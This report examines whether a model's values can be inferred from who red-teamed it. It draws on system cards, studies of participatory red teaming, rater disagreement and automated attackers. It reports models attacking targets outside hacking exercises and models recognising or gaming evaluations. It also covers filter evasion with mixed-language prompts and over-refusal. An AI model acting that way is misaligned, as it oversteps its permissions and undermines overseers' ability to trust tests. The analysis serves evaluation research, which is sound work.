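# How far a model's values can be read from which harms were red-teamed

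## What red teaming is and how it could shape a model's values

Red teaming an AI model means deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully in order to find its failures. Red teamers are the people or programs that write the attacks. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic red-team their models before release and sometimes afterward, and they publish some account of who attacked the models and which harms they looked for. Some researchers think they can also infer a good deal about the finished model from such an account. On this view, if the attackers looked for hate speech and bomb recipes, the model should be careful about both, and perhaps careless about harms the attackers didn't consider.

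*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to US military war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. The colour refers to the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. Computer-security teams borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them. AI developers use it more loosely. An AI red team may never break into anything, and often just talks to the model until it produces something hateful, dangerous or false.

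### How developers make a chat model

A chat model starts with pretraining, in which the developer adjusts a neural network until it predicts the next word well in a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue almost any text, including a racist rant, and has no settled habit of refusing anything.

The next stage, fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample conversations in which an assistant answers a question politely or refuses a request for a poison recipe. Developers usually also use preference data, for which a rater (or annotator) compares two answers to the same request and marks the better or less harmful one. For example, if someone asks how to get even with a noisy neighbour, one answer might suggest a conversation and the other might suggest putting sugar in the petrol tank. The developer uses many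 such marks to train a second network, the preference model, which gives any answer a score. The gap between two scores reflects the estimated chance that a rater would prefer one answer to the other, so no gap means even odds and a wide gap means near certainty. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers that score well, so raters' choices can affect conversations they never see.

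Some of the restraint a user encounters comes from outside the model. A classifier safeguard is a separate program that screens inputs or outputs and can block or reroute them without changing the model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept a sister version, Claude Mythos 5, for vetted partners. The two have the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 except where its classifiers trigger, in which case it scores like Claude Opus 4.8. Someone who put the same biology questions to both versions could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had trained them differently. OpenAI also layers its safeguards, training the model to refuse, adding classifiers and detecting misuse offline.

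### Attackers, raters and harm lists

OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, defines red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. The company's own staff or outside experts may do the probing. In automated red teaming, an AI model writes the attacks. OpenAI used one such model, GPT-Red, in training and testing GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

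*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a 2025 report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues from the research institute Data & Society and the nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events. It finds that most red-teaming exercises follow the same four steps. An organiser gathers critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and analyses the evidence to fix faults and test later models.

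Adversarial Nibbler was a public contest in which people looked for innocent-looking requests that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. The request "people eating fried chicken and watermelon" produced racist stereotypes of Black people. Somebody had to recognise the stereotype for that to count as a finding, and a viewer who didn't know it might have seen nothing wrong. Red teamers write the requests and raters identify the harm, though one person may do both, as the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 red-teaming study did.

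A harm category is a named class of harm under which a developer writes tests and reports results, and the harm list is the full set of these categories. A system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists six harm categories for users under 18: sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders, age-restricted goods and dangerous activities, gore, and self-harm. A held-out test is one whose items or attacker the developer kept out of training. For example, half the prompts in each of the Astra card's fixed tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data.

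Testing for harm can also lead to over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues) mentions refusals to give information on buying a can of coke.

### What counts as a model's values

In this report, a model's values are stable patterns in its behaviour: what it refuses, what it treats as harmful and how it weighs harm against help. For example, a model that gives frightened teenagers a helpline number in nearly every such conversation has a value in this sense, whether or not it has any inner experience.

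A developer's stated principles are separate from its model's values. Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, describe how a model should act, so they are evidence of what the developer wanted. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was its first model to criticise the constitution's rule that the model should obey hard constraints even when it views them as unethical. This shows that a model's output can disagree with its developer's text, although criticising a rule is very different from breaking it. Singh and colleagues found that practitioners often make a similar distinction between what a model does and the policies or norms people use to judge its behaviour.

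Capabilities are separate too, as a test that OpenAI built for Astra shows. OpenAI took the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic test of hacking skill, and planted a second target in the test's own infrastructure, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets 55.4% of the time. Astra never did, although OpenAI rates it a significant step up in hacking ability. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted services does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

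### The four links

Reading a model's values from an account of its red teaming takes four steps, each resting on the one before:

1. Who tests decides what the team looks for and what it calls harmful.
2. What the team looks for and calls harmful decides what enters the record, meaning the transcripts, labels and reports.
3. The record decides what the developer trains into the model or filters around it.
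4. The training decides how the released model behaves.

Suppose a red team includes a woman who has recovered from an eating disorder. She asks the model, in coded terms she remembers from online forums, how to hide weight loss from her family. The model tells her, and she marks the reply as harmful, though a colleague might have seen it as ordinary diet advice. The developer writes a few hundred variations on her request, pairs them with better answers and trains the model on the pairs. The released model now responds to the coded terms with concern. In this case, an outsider who knew she was on the team could have correctly predicted something about the model's values.

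Her red teaming could easily have failed to shape the model's values. Her instructions might have limited her to weapons. The training team might never have read her transcripts. The developer might have filtered out the coded terms without retraining the model, which would change what users see but not the model's values. Or the model might have learned only those terms and missed the ones that replaced them a year later.

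The reading fails if any of the four links breaks. A reader who is 80% confident of each link, and treats them as independent, should be only about 41% confident of the whole chain (0.8⁴). If a link does break, the make-up of the red team was no guide to how the model behaves on the harm in question. The model may still behave well for some other reason, such as training on a behaviour specification.

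### The claim that the team determines the values

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) state the idea in its strongest form, covering all four links. They write that the composition of a red team "determines which values are reflected and which risk ..." when people evaluate, modify and align AI.

Their own study mainly addresses the first. They recruited 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, a group often judged inferior to people from universities in Seoul, and asked them to provoke chatbots into expressing that prejudice. The participants turned their experience of discrimination into attack strategies, but the work caused them some stress and worsened how they saw their own group. This is decent evidence that such people can contribute to red teaming. But the study examined only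 the participants and their methods. It had no comparison group, and Kim and colleagues leave a direct comparison of insiders and outsiders to future research. It also didn't trace how the findings affected a later model.

The only source cited for the word "determines" is an essay by Gillespie and colleagues, which makes a milder claim. They say the essay isn't based on any particular empirical study. They argue from the history of social media, where platforms that first relied on their own engineers to judge content often underestimated the harms faced by women and minorities. They ask whose values developers use and who decides what counts as harm. They also concede that outsiders don't know how many of the problems found by red teams have been fixed, which means outsiders don't know how closely training followed the red-teaming record.

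The assertion traces back through its citations to a question, "whose values", that Feffer and colleagues raised about the research literature. They found one benchmark that tests for alignment with Chinese values, while others may reflect those of the English-speaking or Western world.

Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic (two) and the organisers at the hacking conference DEF CON. They conclude that the choice of team, and the time and resources it gets, can bias both the risks it investigates and what it finds. They also separate risks that people define differently, such as hate speech, from risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaking private data. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with the disputed kind and 19 only with the agreed kind. Most of the work therefore seems to have gone into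 the disputed kind, where the identity of the tester should matter most. They found much less evidence about what happened after the exercises. All six turned up problem behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and it was often hard to tell whether the developer had dealt with the problem. They also report other researchers' warning that a more diverse team would not solve every problem.

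For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. The paper argues that these datasets define what counts as harm, and that decisions about which harms to include shape the guardrails and mitigations that follow. The interviews show how much judgement goes into a dataset, but the study assumes the effect on later guardrails rather than testing it.

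The timing of red teaming further weakens the claim that a red team's make-up determines a model's values. Most of the practitioners who spoke to Singh and colleagues thought red teaming worked best late, after other assessments and just before release, and the public events let outsiders evaluate only systems that companies had already built. A team that starts when training is nearly over can determine little about the model's values. OpenAI told NIST that it brings in red teamers as early as is reasonable so that their findings can feed into safety work, but it said only that the findings "may inform" mitigations. This evidence suggests that a red team's make-up influences what the team finds, but none of these works tests the much larger claim that it determines the released model's values.

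### What OpenAI told NIST

OpenAI wrote in its 2024 submission that red teaming on its own "will not quantify the probability or propensity" of a model to produce harmful content, and does not give enough information to measure how severe a harm is. A red teamer who gets a bomb recipe on the fortieth try has shown that the model can produce one, but not how often it would do so for ordinary users, who don't try forty times. Expert red teaming also aims for breadth over depth. OpenAI uses its findings to build a larger set of labelled examples, which can be used to measure a particular risk in later models.

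This is consistent with the claim about red-team composition, because a team could change a model a great deal without ever measuring it. But it makes behaviour harder to predict from a published account. The findings may never have reached training, and even if they did, they don't show how often the model fails.

Singh and colleagues likewise say that red-teaming datasets can't be assumed to show how often a model fails, or wrongly refuses, in normal use. One of their interviewees, an expert in auditing algorithms, gave the example of an image generator that draws every nurse as a white woman. He said this is a real fault but matters less if nobody is asking for pictures of nurses, which the developer can learn only by watching how people use the model after release.

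## Finding out who did the testing

An outsider who wants to predict a model's behaviour from its red team first has to find out who was on the team. System cards seldom put this in one place. The introduction may mention crowdworkers, a chapter on weapons may describe a panel of biologists, and a chapter on jailbreaks may refer to a security firm. These groups often had different instructions, and some of them tested a different version of the model from the one the public gets. It's best to fill in a separate sheet for each group, with eight questions:

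1. How many people took part?
2. How did the developer find them? They might be its own staff, people who answered an open call, a contractor's employees or workers on an online platform.
3. Which countries did they come from, and in which languages did they write their attacks? Someone who speaks Hausa may still have tested the model only in English.
4. What did they know about? Personal experience of a harm counts here, as well as professional training.
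5. Who paid them?
6. Which version of the model did they test, and how long before release?
7. Did they choose their own targets, or did the developer assign them?
8. Who decided whether an attack had succeeded?

The last two questions can outweigh the rest. Suppose a developer hired fifty testers from fifty countries, told them all to look for bomb recipes, and scored their work with a program that recognises such recipes. The record of their testing would be about bomb recipes, almost regardless of who the testers were.

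### Cards from 2023 and 2024

In August 2022, seven months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it. It recruited over 50, in fields such as cybersecurity, biological risk, law and healthcare. In its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), OpenAI warned that the group leaned toward people with higher education or industry experience and people with ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably affected how they interpreted risks and probed the model's politics and values. The warning helps readers identify the direction of the likely bias, but not its size.

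Meta used a much larger group for Llama 2. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that over 350 people took part, including employees, contract workers and outside vendors. Their fields ranged from election fraud to creative writing. Meta gave them definitions of its risk categories and a handful of examples, then assigned each person to a subteam focused on one category or method of attack. The testers judged the results themselves, rating the degree of risk in their conversations on a five-point scale. Because Meta chose the targets, a tester on the weapons subteam who noticed that the model gave callous advice about grief would have had little reason to pursue it. The exercises targeted only English outputs, although some prompts were in other languages.

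OpenAI described how it recruits in its 2024 submission to NIST. It had put out a call the year before for a standing Red Teaming Network, and it selected applicants on these criteria:

- expertise or experience in a relevant domain
- a passion for improving AI safety
- no conflicts of interest
- diverse backgrounds, including traditionally underrepresented groups
- diverse geography
- fluency in more than one language
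- technical ability, which was helpful but not required

OpenAI adds that by "expert" it means someone with domain knowledge or lived experience, so a person who had recovered from an eating disorder could qualify without a medical degree. But the criterion about passion may narrow the pool of testers. Someone who thinks that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products, and that models refuse far too much, could judge over-refusal very well but would probably not apply.

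These are also criteria for joining a pool, and the team that tests a particular model may be quite different. OpenAI told NIST that it chooses which domains to test based on expected uses, early signs of new capabilities, past problems with its content policies and the political context, such as the many elections held in 2024. It expected the best mix of testers to change from model to model. A reader who knows the criteria but not the domains therefore knows what kind of person might have been on the team, but not whether it included chemists, for example.

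The figures for GPT-4o suggest that OpenAI took the criteria about geography and language seriously. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. They tested successive versions of the model from early March to late June 2024, so at least some started early enough for their findings to affect training. Later that year, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues described the company's method in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024). They treat the choice of testers as one of several design decisions, along with which version of the model the testers see and what instructions and interface they get.

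### Cards from 2026

The GPT-6 Astra card describes several kinds of outside testers, including four private organisations that looked for jailbreaks. In its account of that work, OpenAI doesn't name the organisations or give the testers' headcount, nationalities or languages, but it does describe how they worked. They combined human expertise with automated methods and were familiar with OpenAI's policies from many launches. Their testing interface showed them which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack, which ordinary users can't see. They also sent OpenAI their attack transcripts so that it could reproduce and fix the weaknesses.

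OpenAI asked these organisations to look for jailbreaks that unlocked behaviour its policies are meant to block. It then judged severity in two steps, first by how much prohibited behaviour the jailbreak unlocked and then by how much it damaged the model's ability to do the task. No attack met the criteria. This is encouraging about the safeguards as a whole, but it is little evidence about harms that OpenAI's policies permit, since those wouldn't have counted as findings under these rules.

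Other outside groups had more freedom to choose their targets. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, built its own test after models had recently attacked real open-source projects. It gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules forbade access more explicitly. OpenAI had found no such attacks in its own test with planted targets, described earlier. The two set-ups differ in many ways, and Astra often suspected that the UK environment was fake, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the testers alone. But a reader who had only OpenAI's test would have formed a better opinion of Astra.

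How long the testers had also matters. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of those days. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way, partly because it had so little time and partly because Astra so often recognised that it was being tested.

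Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has a short paragraph on crowdworkers. Anthropic finds them through data-work platforms, and they help with "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The paragraph doesn't separate raters from red teamers. It contains no numbers, countries, languages or rates of pay, though Anthropic says it requires fair compensation and safe working practices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published less than six weeks earlier, has almost exactly the same paragraph, which suggests that the text describes a standing arrangement and can't be used to identify who tested either model.

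Anthropic gives more detail about its specialists. Panels of experts in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5.1. They scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists gave a median score of 2. Two of the chemistry experts thought the model was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

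The sheet below covers three of these groups, based on what each developer wrote about that group. "No information" means only that the developer's passage about the group doesn't give that detail.

| Question | Private jailbreak testers, GPT-6 Astra | Crowdworkers, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Weapons experts, Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many? | Four organisations, no headcount | No information | At least three in chemistry, no total |
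| Found how? | Long-standing relationships with OpenAI | Data-work platforms | Internal and external panels |
| Countries and languages? | No information | No information | No information |
| Expertise? | Red-teaming OpenAI's earlier models | No information | Chemical and biological defence, virology, biosecurity |
| Paid by? | No information | Platforms under contract to Anthropic | No information |
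| Version tested? | Model with its safeguards, before release | No information | Mostly an earlier version without harmlessness training |
| Who chose targets? | OpenAI, through its policies | No information | Anthropic chose the field, and experts developed scenarios |
| Who judged success? | OpenAI, with a hacking benchmark | No information | The experts, on a fixed scale |

According to the entry about versions in the last column, the weapons experts mostly used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic had not trained to refuse harmful requests. Their scores are evidence about what Mythos 5.1 knows but almost no evidence about its values, because Anthropic had deliberately left out the behaviour that a reader would want to predict.

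The label "red teaming" can mislead too. Anthropic also ran what it calls a beneficial red-teaming exercise, in which nobody was trying to make the model misbehave. Five biologists with PhDs each worked with a specialist in language models, and they had 16 hours to plan a defence of crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Independent experts graded the plans and couldn't reliably tell those of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. The word "tester" can mislead in the same way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's November announcement of the next models, uses "testers" for people who found that the models communicate more clearly. They belong on the sheet only if they also attacked the model.

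OpenAI's disclosures have shifted from who the testers were to how the testing was done. The GPT-4o card gives the number of countries and languages the outside testers represented, while the Astra card describes what the private jailbreak testers could see, how OpenAI scored them and how much computing power one part of the automated search used. Anthropic published demographic figures for its 2022 red team in a research paper, but its 2026 paragraph on crowdworkers has none. That comparison isn't quite fair, since research papers usually contain more detail than system cards. Still, the newer accounts are less useful than the older ones for inferring values from who the testers were, probably in part because programs now do much of the attacking.

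### When the attacker is a model

Half the sheet, including the questions about nationality and pay, doesn't apply to an attacking model. But people still make choices that affect which harms are found, just as picking a team does. Someone writes the goals, such as "get instructions for making nerve gas". The attacking model writes a prompt, the target model replies, and a judge, usually another model, scores the reply. The attacker then tries again, keeping what worked. If nobody wrote a goal about eating disorders, the attacker won't look for that harm however long it runs. And if the judge doesn't recognise coded talk about weight loss as harmful, the attacker could get a harmful reply that the judge scores as harmless.

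Describing the composition of an automated red team therefore means identifying who wrote its goals, which harms they told it to seek, and which model judges success.

Astra's fixed jailbreak tests covered biological, violent and cybersecurity-related harms. OpenAI instructed its attacking models, including GPT-Red, to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. Other automated searches could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies. This access makes an attacker stronger, because it can see why an attempt failed, but it may also narrow what the attacker looks for. An attacker that works from written policies should be good at finding ways to break them, and has less reason to look for harms they leave out.

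The people who choose the harms may never write an attack. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 virologists, synthetic biologists and other specialists to prepare for future models that might help experts create new pathogens. The specialists helped OpenAI decide which bottlenecks to worry about and which evaluations to use. If OpenAI later turns those bottlenecks into goals for an attacking model, these specialists will have influenced the search more than most human red teamers do, so they belong on the sheet.

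OpenAI tested Astra on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm through long conversations with simulated users, and measured how many of the model's replies complied with OpenAI's policies. Because the testers were characters, it would help to know whether clinicians wrote them, or people who had been through such a crisis, or another model working from a short description. OpenAI's account of the tests describes the simulated users as realistic but adversarial, and doesn't identify who wrote them.

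Someone also has to write the judge's instructions. In one analysis, OpenAI used an older model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to judge whether Astra had behaved well only because it was thinking about how OpenAI would grade or monitor it. For the hacking test with planted targets, the judge was instructed not to count a general awareness of being in an evaluation as awareness of the trap. That's a reasonable rule, but a stricter one would have produced a different rate. SecureBio, an outside group that tested Astra's biology safeguards, decided which requests the model should refuse and had a jury of models decide whether evasive answers counted as refusals. By that standard, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused. A biologist with a different view of what is dangerous would have started from a different list and might have got a different percentage.

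Sometimes the judge is the model under test. When Anthropic ran the ExploitGym hacking benchmark, each model judged whether its own successful attacks had used the intended flaw. The benchmark's creators had checked this kind of judging against transcripts that experts had audited, which is reassuring. The same arrangement would be riskier in a test of harm, because a model that doesn't recognize an insult could write one in its reply and then miss it when judging that reply.

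### Mistakes in reading the sheet

The nationalities on a completed sheet don't establish the testers' viewpoints, so the 29 countries of the GPT-4o testers don't amount to 29 outlooks. A cryptographer in Lagos and one in Toronto may agree about nearly every harm a chatbot could cause, while two neighbours in Toronto may disagree about blasphemy, guns and swearing. If OpenAI chose the testers by the criteria it gave NIST, they also shared an enthusiasm for AI safety. OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 was better in this respect because it mentioned education and profession as well as country. The GPT-4o testers spoke 45 languages between them, but that count doesn't show how many attacks they wrote in each.

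The number of testers in a group is a poor guide to its influence. Meta had over 350 testers, but whoever defined its risk categories affected what all of them looked for. For automated testing, the equivalent of headcount is computing time. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated red teaming of Astra took 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 23 years on a single chip, counting only the work of the model under attack. That much searching should make it harder for an attacker to find a new way to reach the same goals, but it doesn't cover harms that weren't among those goals. Small groups can also matter more than their size suggests. Mythos 5.1 received only three chemistry scores, so replacing the expert who gave it 0 could have changed the panel's verdict considerably.

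The other common mistake is to assume that a group took no part in the testing because a document doesn't mention it. Anthropic's paragraph on crowdworkers doesn't list their countries, but they may still be a very varied group. System cards are also long, and a group not mentioned in one chapter may appear in another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through the card for Anthropic's November models and gives a separate heading to a report by METR, an outside evaluator. Someone who read only the introduction could easily miss that report.

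A null result can also mislead. The four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI says it put mitigations in place. A reader who saw only the private testers' result might have concluded that there was nothing to find.

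## Estimating what a different team would have found or judged

Knowing who tested a model helps predict its behaviour only if other people would have produced a different record. Attackers from elsewhere might write requests that nobody on the original team thought of, and other raters might judge different replies to be harmful.

It's best to estimate the two effects separately, because the evidence about raters is much better. Researchers can show one conversation to a hundred raters and compare their answers. It's much harder to have two teams attack the same model with the same instructions, training and pay, and researchers have rarely tried.

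### What local attackers look for

The largest comparison of attackers involves image generators. In *Going PLACES*, Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) worked with universities in Cape Coast (Ghana), Kano (Nigeria), and Mangalore and Phagwara (India). They chose smaller Indian cities because testers tend to come from the big ones. Each university recruited up to 200 students, and faculty supervised them for 12 weeks. A student typed a prompt, looked at 12 images from several generators, submitted any harmful ones and explained what was wrong with them. The dataset, PLACES, has 26,139 pairs of a prompt and a harmful image, from at least 524 people.

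The students' results can be compared with those from Adversarial Nibbler, the public contest described earlier, because both groups used the same interface. Nibbler had collected 3,025 pairs from 104 people, an estimated 57% of them in North America.

Both groups found violent and sexually explicit images. The students also reported harms that fit none of the categories on the form. In Ghana, someone objected to a picture of Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, when fishing is taboo. Participants in India flagged people wearing sandals into a temple, and a monitor lizard inside a house, which one of them considered a very bad omen. The prompt "An Ewe surgeon performing heart surgery" produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep, apparently because the name of this Ghanaian people is also the English word for a female sheep. A tester who had never heard of the Ewe wouldn't have written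 that prompt.

Only 83 prompts appear in both sets, but this is weak evidence that the sets differ overall, because people typing freely seldom write identical sentences. It would help to know how many prompts two random halves of the Nibbler players had in common. Much of the material found only in Nibbler came from a single player. Nibbler had a higher share of prompts with at least one culturally specific term (74% against 58%), but the students covered more aspects of culture. They referred more often to food, places, rituals and local law, while Nibbler's players referred more often to art.

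They also had coaching. Before they started, they attended workshops on AI safety and brainstormed prompts based on local metaphors and symbols. During the 12 weeks, the researchers encouraged them to draw on their own experience and circulated examples of novel and repetitive prompts. Students in Ohio might also have produced more varied prompts with this much help, so the comparison measures the effects of location and coaching together. But coaching can't explain everything, because a general workshop on AI safety wouldn't have taught students in Ohio about Ga fishermen and Tuesdays.

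Local attackers also bring local languages, and the students used between 25 and 55 per region, often mixed with English. Rastogi and colleagues ran mixed-language prompts from the contests, along with English translations, through two text filters, ShieldGemma and Perspective API. ShieldGemma missed about 39% of the mixed-language prompts whose English translations it flagged. In one failure of this kind, a filter flagged a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a "masjid" as unsafe only when the word was "mosque".

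The errors also went the other way. ShieldGemma flagged 2.13% of prompts only in English and 1.57% only in the mixed-language original, while the figures for Perspective API were 5.27% and 4.97%. Mixing languages therefore made the filters less consistent but hardly more lenient overall. A team that tested only in English would have missed both the harmful prompts that the filters let through and the harmless ones they flagged, such as a request for a man holding "igiya", which means rope.

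A developer might not accept everything a local team reports. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how an image generator should respond when someone asks for a picture of a bad omen. Refusing to draw a black cat crossing a road would seem like over-refusal to most people, including many who live where the superstition is common. A team from Phagwara would almost certainly have added to the record, but some of its additions might never have affected a model's values.

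### How organisers steer attackers

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a similar exercise with chatbots in late 2024, with Humane Intelligence. The participants were 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asian countries, and over 300 people from seven countries who took part online. They looked for cultural bias in four models, including versions of Claude and Llama, in English and a regional language. The organisers told them to behave like ordinary users.

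Before the event, the experts from each country chose the three kinds of bias that concerned them most. The Singaporeans chose race or ethnicity, religion, and socio-economic status. The Vietnamese chose gender, age and geography, so the two lists had nothing in common. India's experts added caste, which wasn't one of the standard categories, and South Korea's added physical appearance. No country's top three included disability or sexual orientation, so a panel drawn from all nine countries could still have neglected both. The lists are also rather weak evidence about national concerns, because the 54 experts averaged only about six per country, and a different group from Vietnam might have chosen differently.

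The half-day challenge produced 1,335 successful attacks, 86.1% of which needed only one message. The scoring system encouraged single-message attacks because they are easier to turn into benchmarks, so that figure may overstate how easy the models are to provoke. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the successes. That share depends partly on how many attacks people attempted in each language, so it isn't a failure rate, and many participants were presumably more fluent in their own language than in English. IMDA describes its results as indicative.

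IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the event's next edition, in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested AI apps for leaks of private data. Someone who knew only the participants' countries would probably have guessed that they were testing for cultural bias again.

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) also clearly shows the effect of instructions. Red teamers in the United States tested a chatbot, following instructions that a program generated for each conversation. The instructions specified a rule to break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate, but let the red teamers choose the topic. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a group to target, such as Black women.

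Weidinger and colleagues then sorted nearly 4,000 of these conversations into 20 themes, along with similar numbers from Anthropic's 2022 red team and a public contest at DEF CON. Gender and race bias accounted for 1,013 conversations from STAR, 140 from Anthropic and 45 from DEF CON. STAR had instructed its participants to look for this kind of bias, while the other two projects gave people more freedom.

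### Attackers who are targets of the harm

People who have suffered from a prejudice may know how to bring it out in a chatbot. In the South Korean study of prejudice against regional universities, Kim and colleagues gave 20 participants 45 minutes each. The participants made 82 attacks and judged 52 of them successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. One participant who had worked as a private tutor had the chatbot play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university, then mocks the tutor to a friend. The participants also objected to replies that treated discrimination as a fact of life and advised the user to overcome it, which an outsider might have thought was sensible career advice.

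These results don't establish that insiders are better attackers. The participants worked from templates that suggested general methods of attack, and they judged their own success. Graduates of universities in Seoul might have done just as well with the same templates.

In STAR, Weidinger and colleagues compared attackers who belonged to the targeted group (insiders) with attackers who didn't (outsiders), aiming for each to make half of the attacks. Insiders got the model to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%. Counting any broken rule, the rates were 41% and 35%. Neither difference is statistically significant, so an insider following STAR's instructions was about as likely to succeed as an outsider.

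This is the best evidence available against the idea that a team needs members of the affected group to find a harm, but it has two gaps. A success rate doesn't show whether insiders found subtler or more varied stereotypes. STAR also dealt with race and gender in the United States, where most people know the common stereotypes about one another's groups. Being an insider probably matters more when outsiders have never heard of the prejudice. For example, few people outside South Korea would know how a parent in Seoul might talk about a tutor from a regional university.

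The work can also hurt the people who do it. Participants in the South Korean study reported more distress after the task than before, with an effect size of 1.08 (0.8 conventionally counts as large). They also became more conscious of stigma, although their opinion of themselves didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. The study had no comparison group, so it's unclear how much of these effects came from seeing abuse about themselves rather than abuse in general. In PLACES, roughly 39% of the students in Punjab used the counsellor the organisers provided.

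Protecting participants may affect what a team finds. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested that the task could harm them. That was surely right, but some of them may have experienced the worst discrimination, so a team that includes affected people can still lack those who were affected most.

### Showing different raters the same conversation

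Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 raters in the United States read the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. A single "yes" counted as a rating of unsafe. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104: 25 white, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Just over 60% of their ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

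In-house safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority label in 34% of cases, so replacing this crowd with experts would have changed about a third of the verdicts. The experts labelled 30% of the conversations unsafe that the crowd labelled safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. These experts also write guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying rules that the crowd didn't know as well. Disagreement would probably be lower for everyday conversations, since Aroyo and colleagues picked adversarial ones and balanced those already labelled safe and unsafe.

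STAR directly compares ratings by members of a targeted group with ratings by outsiders. Members thought the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of their ratings, against 41% for outsiders. For the rule against stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper's combined figures for the two rules are less reliable. Its tables give 45% for members and 38% or 39% for outsiders, while its main text gives 30% for outsiders. Even 39% is odd, because the outsiders' figure was 41% for each rule separately.

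Members and outsiders also objected to different things. Members more often objected to indirect references to their group and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot let a user's prejudice pass without comment, and more likely to excuse a reply that contained a disclaimer. A panel of outsiders would therefore have flagged some replies that a panel of members let through, even though it flagged fewer overall.

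### Telling group disagreement from individual disagreement

If five Asian raters and five white raters disagree about a conversation, the reason may have nothing to do with ethnicity, because any ten people might have split the same way. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, propose a method for telling the difference. It uses three measures:

- **In-group cohesion (C_I)** is how much the members of a group agree with one another.
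- **Cross-group cohesion (C_X)** is how much members agree with people outside the group.
- **The Group Association Index (GAI)** is the first divided by the second:

GAI = C_I / C_X

An index of 1 means that a group's members agree with one another about as much as they agree with outsiders, so the group has no distinct shared view. Above 1, they agree more with one another. Below 1, they agree more with outsiders, which suggests that the group's label covers several kinds of people with different views.

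The method works with various measures of agreement. For C_I, the main results use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). Alpha is 1 if all raters agree and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. C_X uses a similar measure that compares only pairs of raters from different groups.

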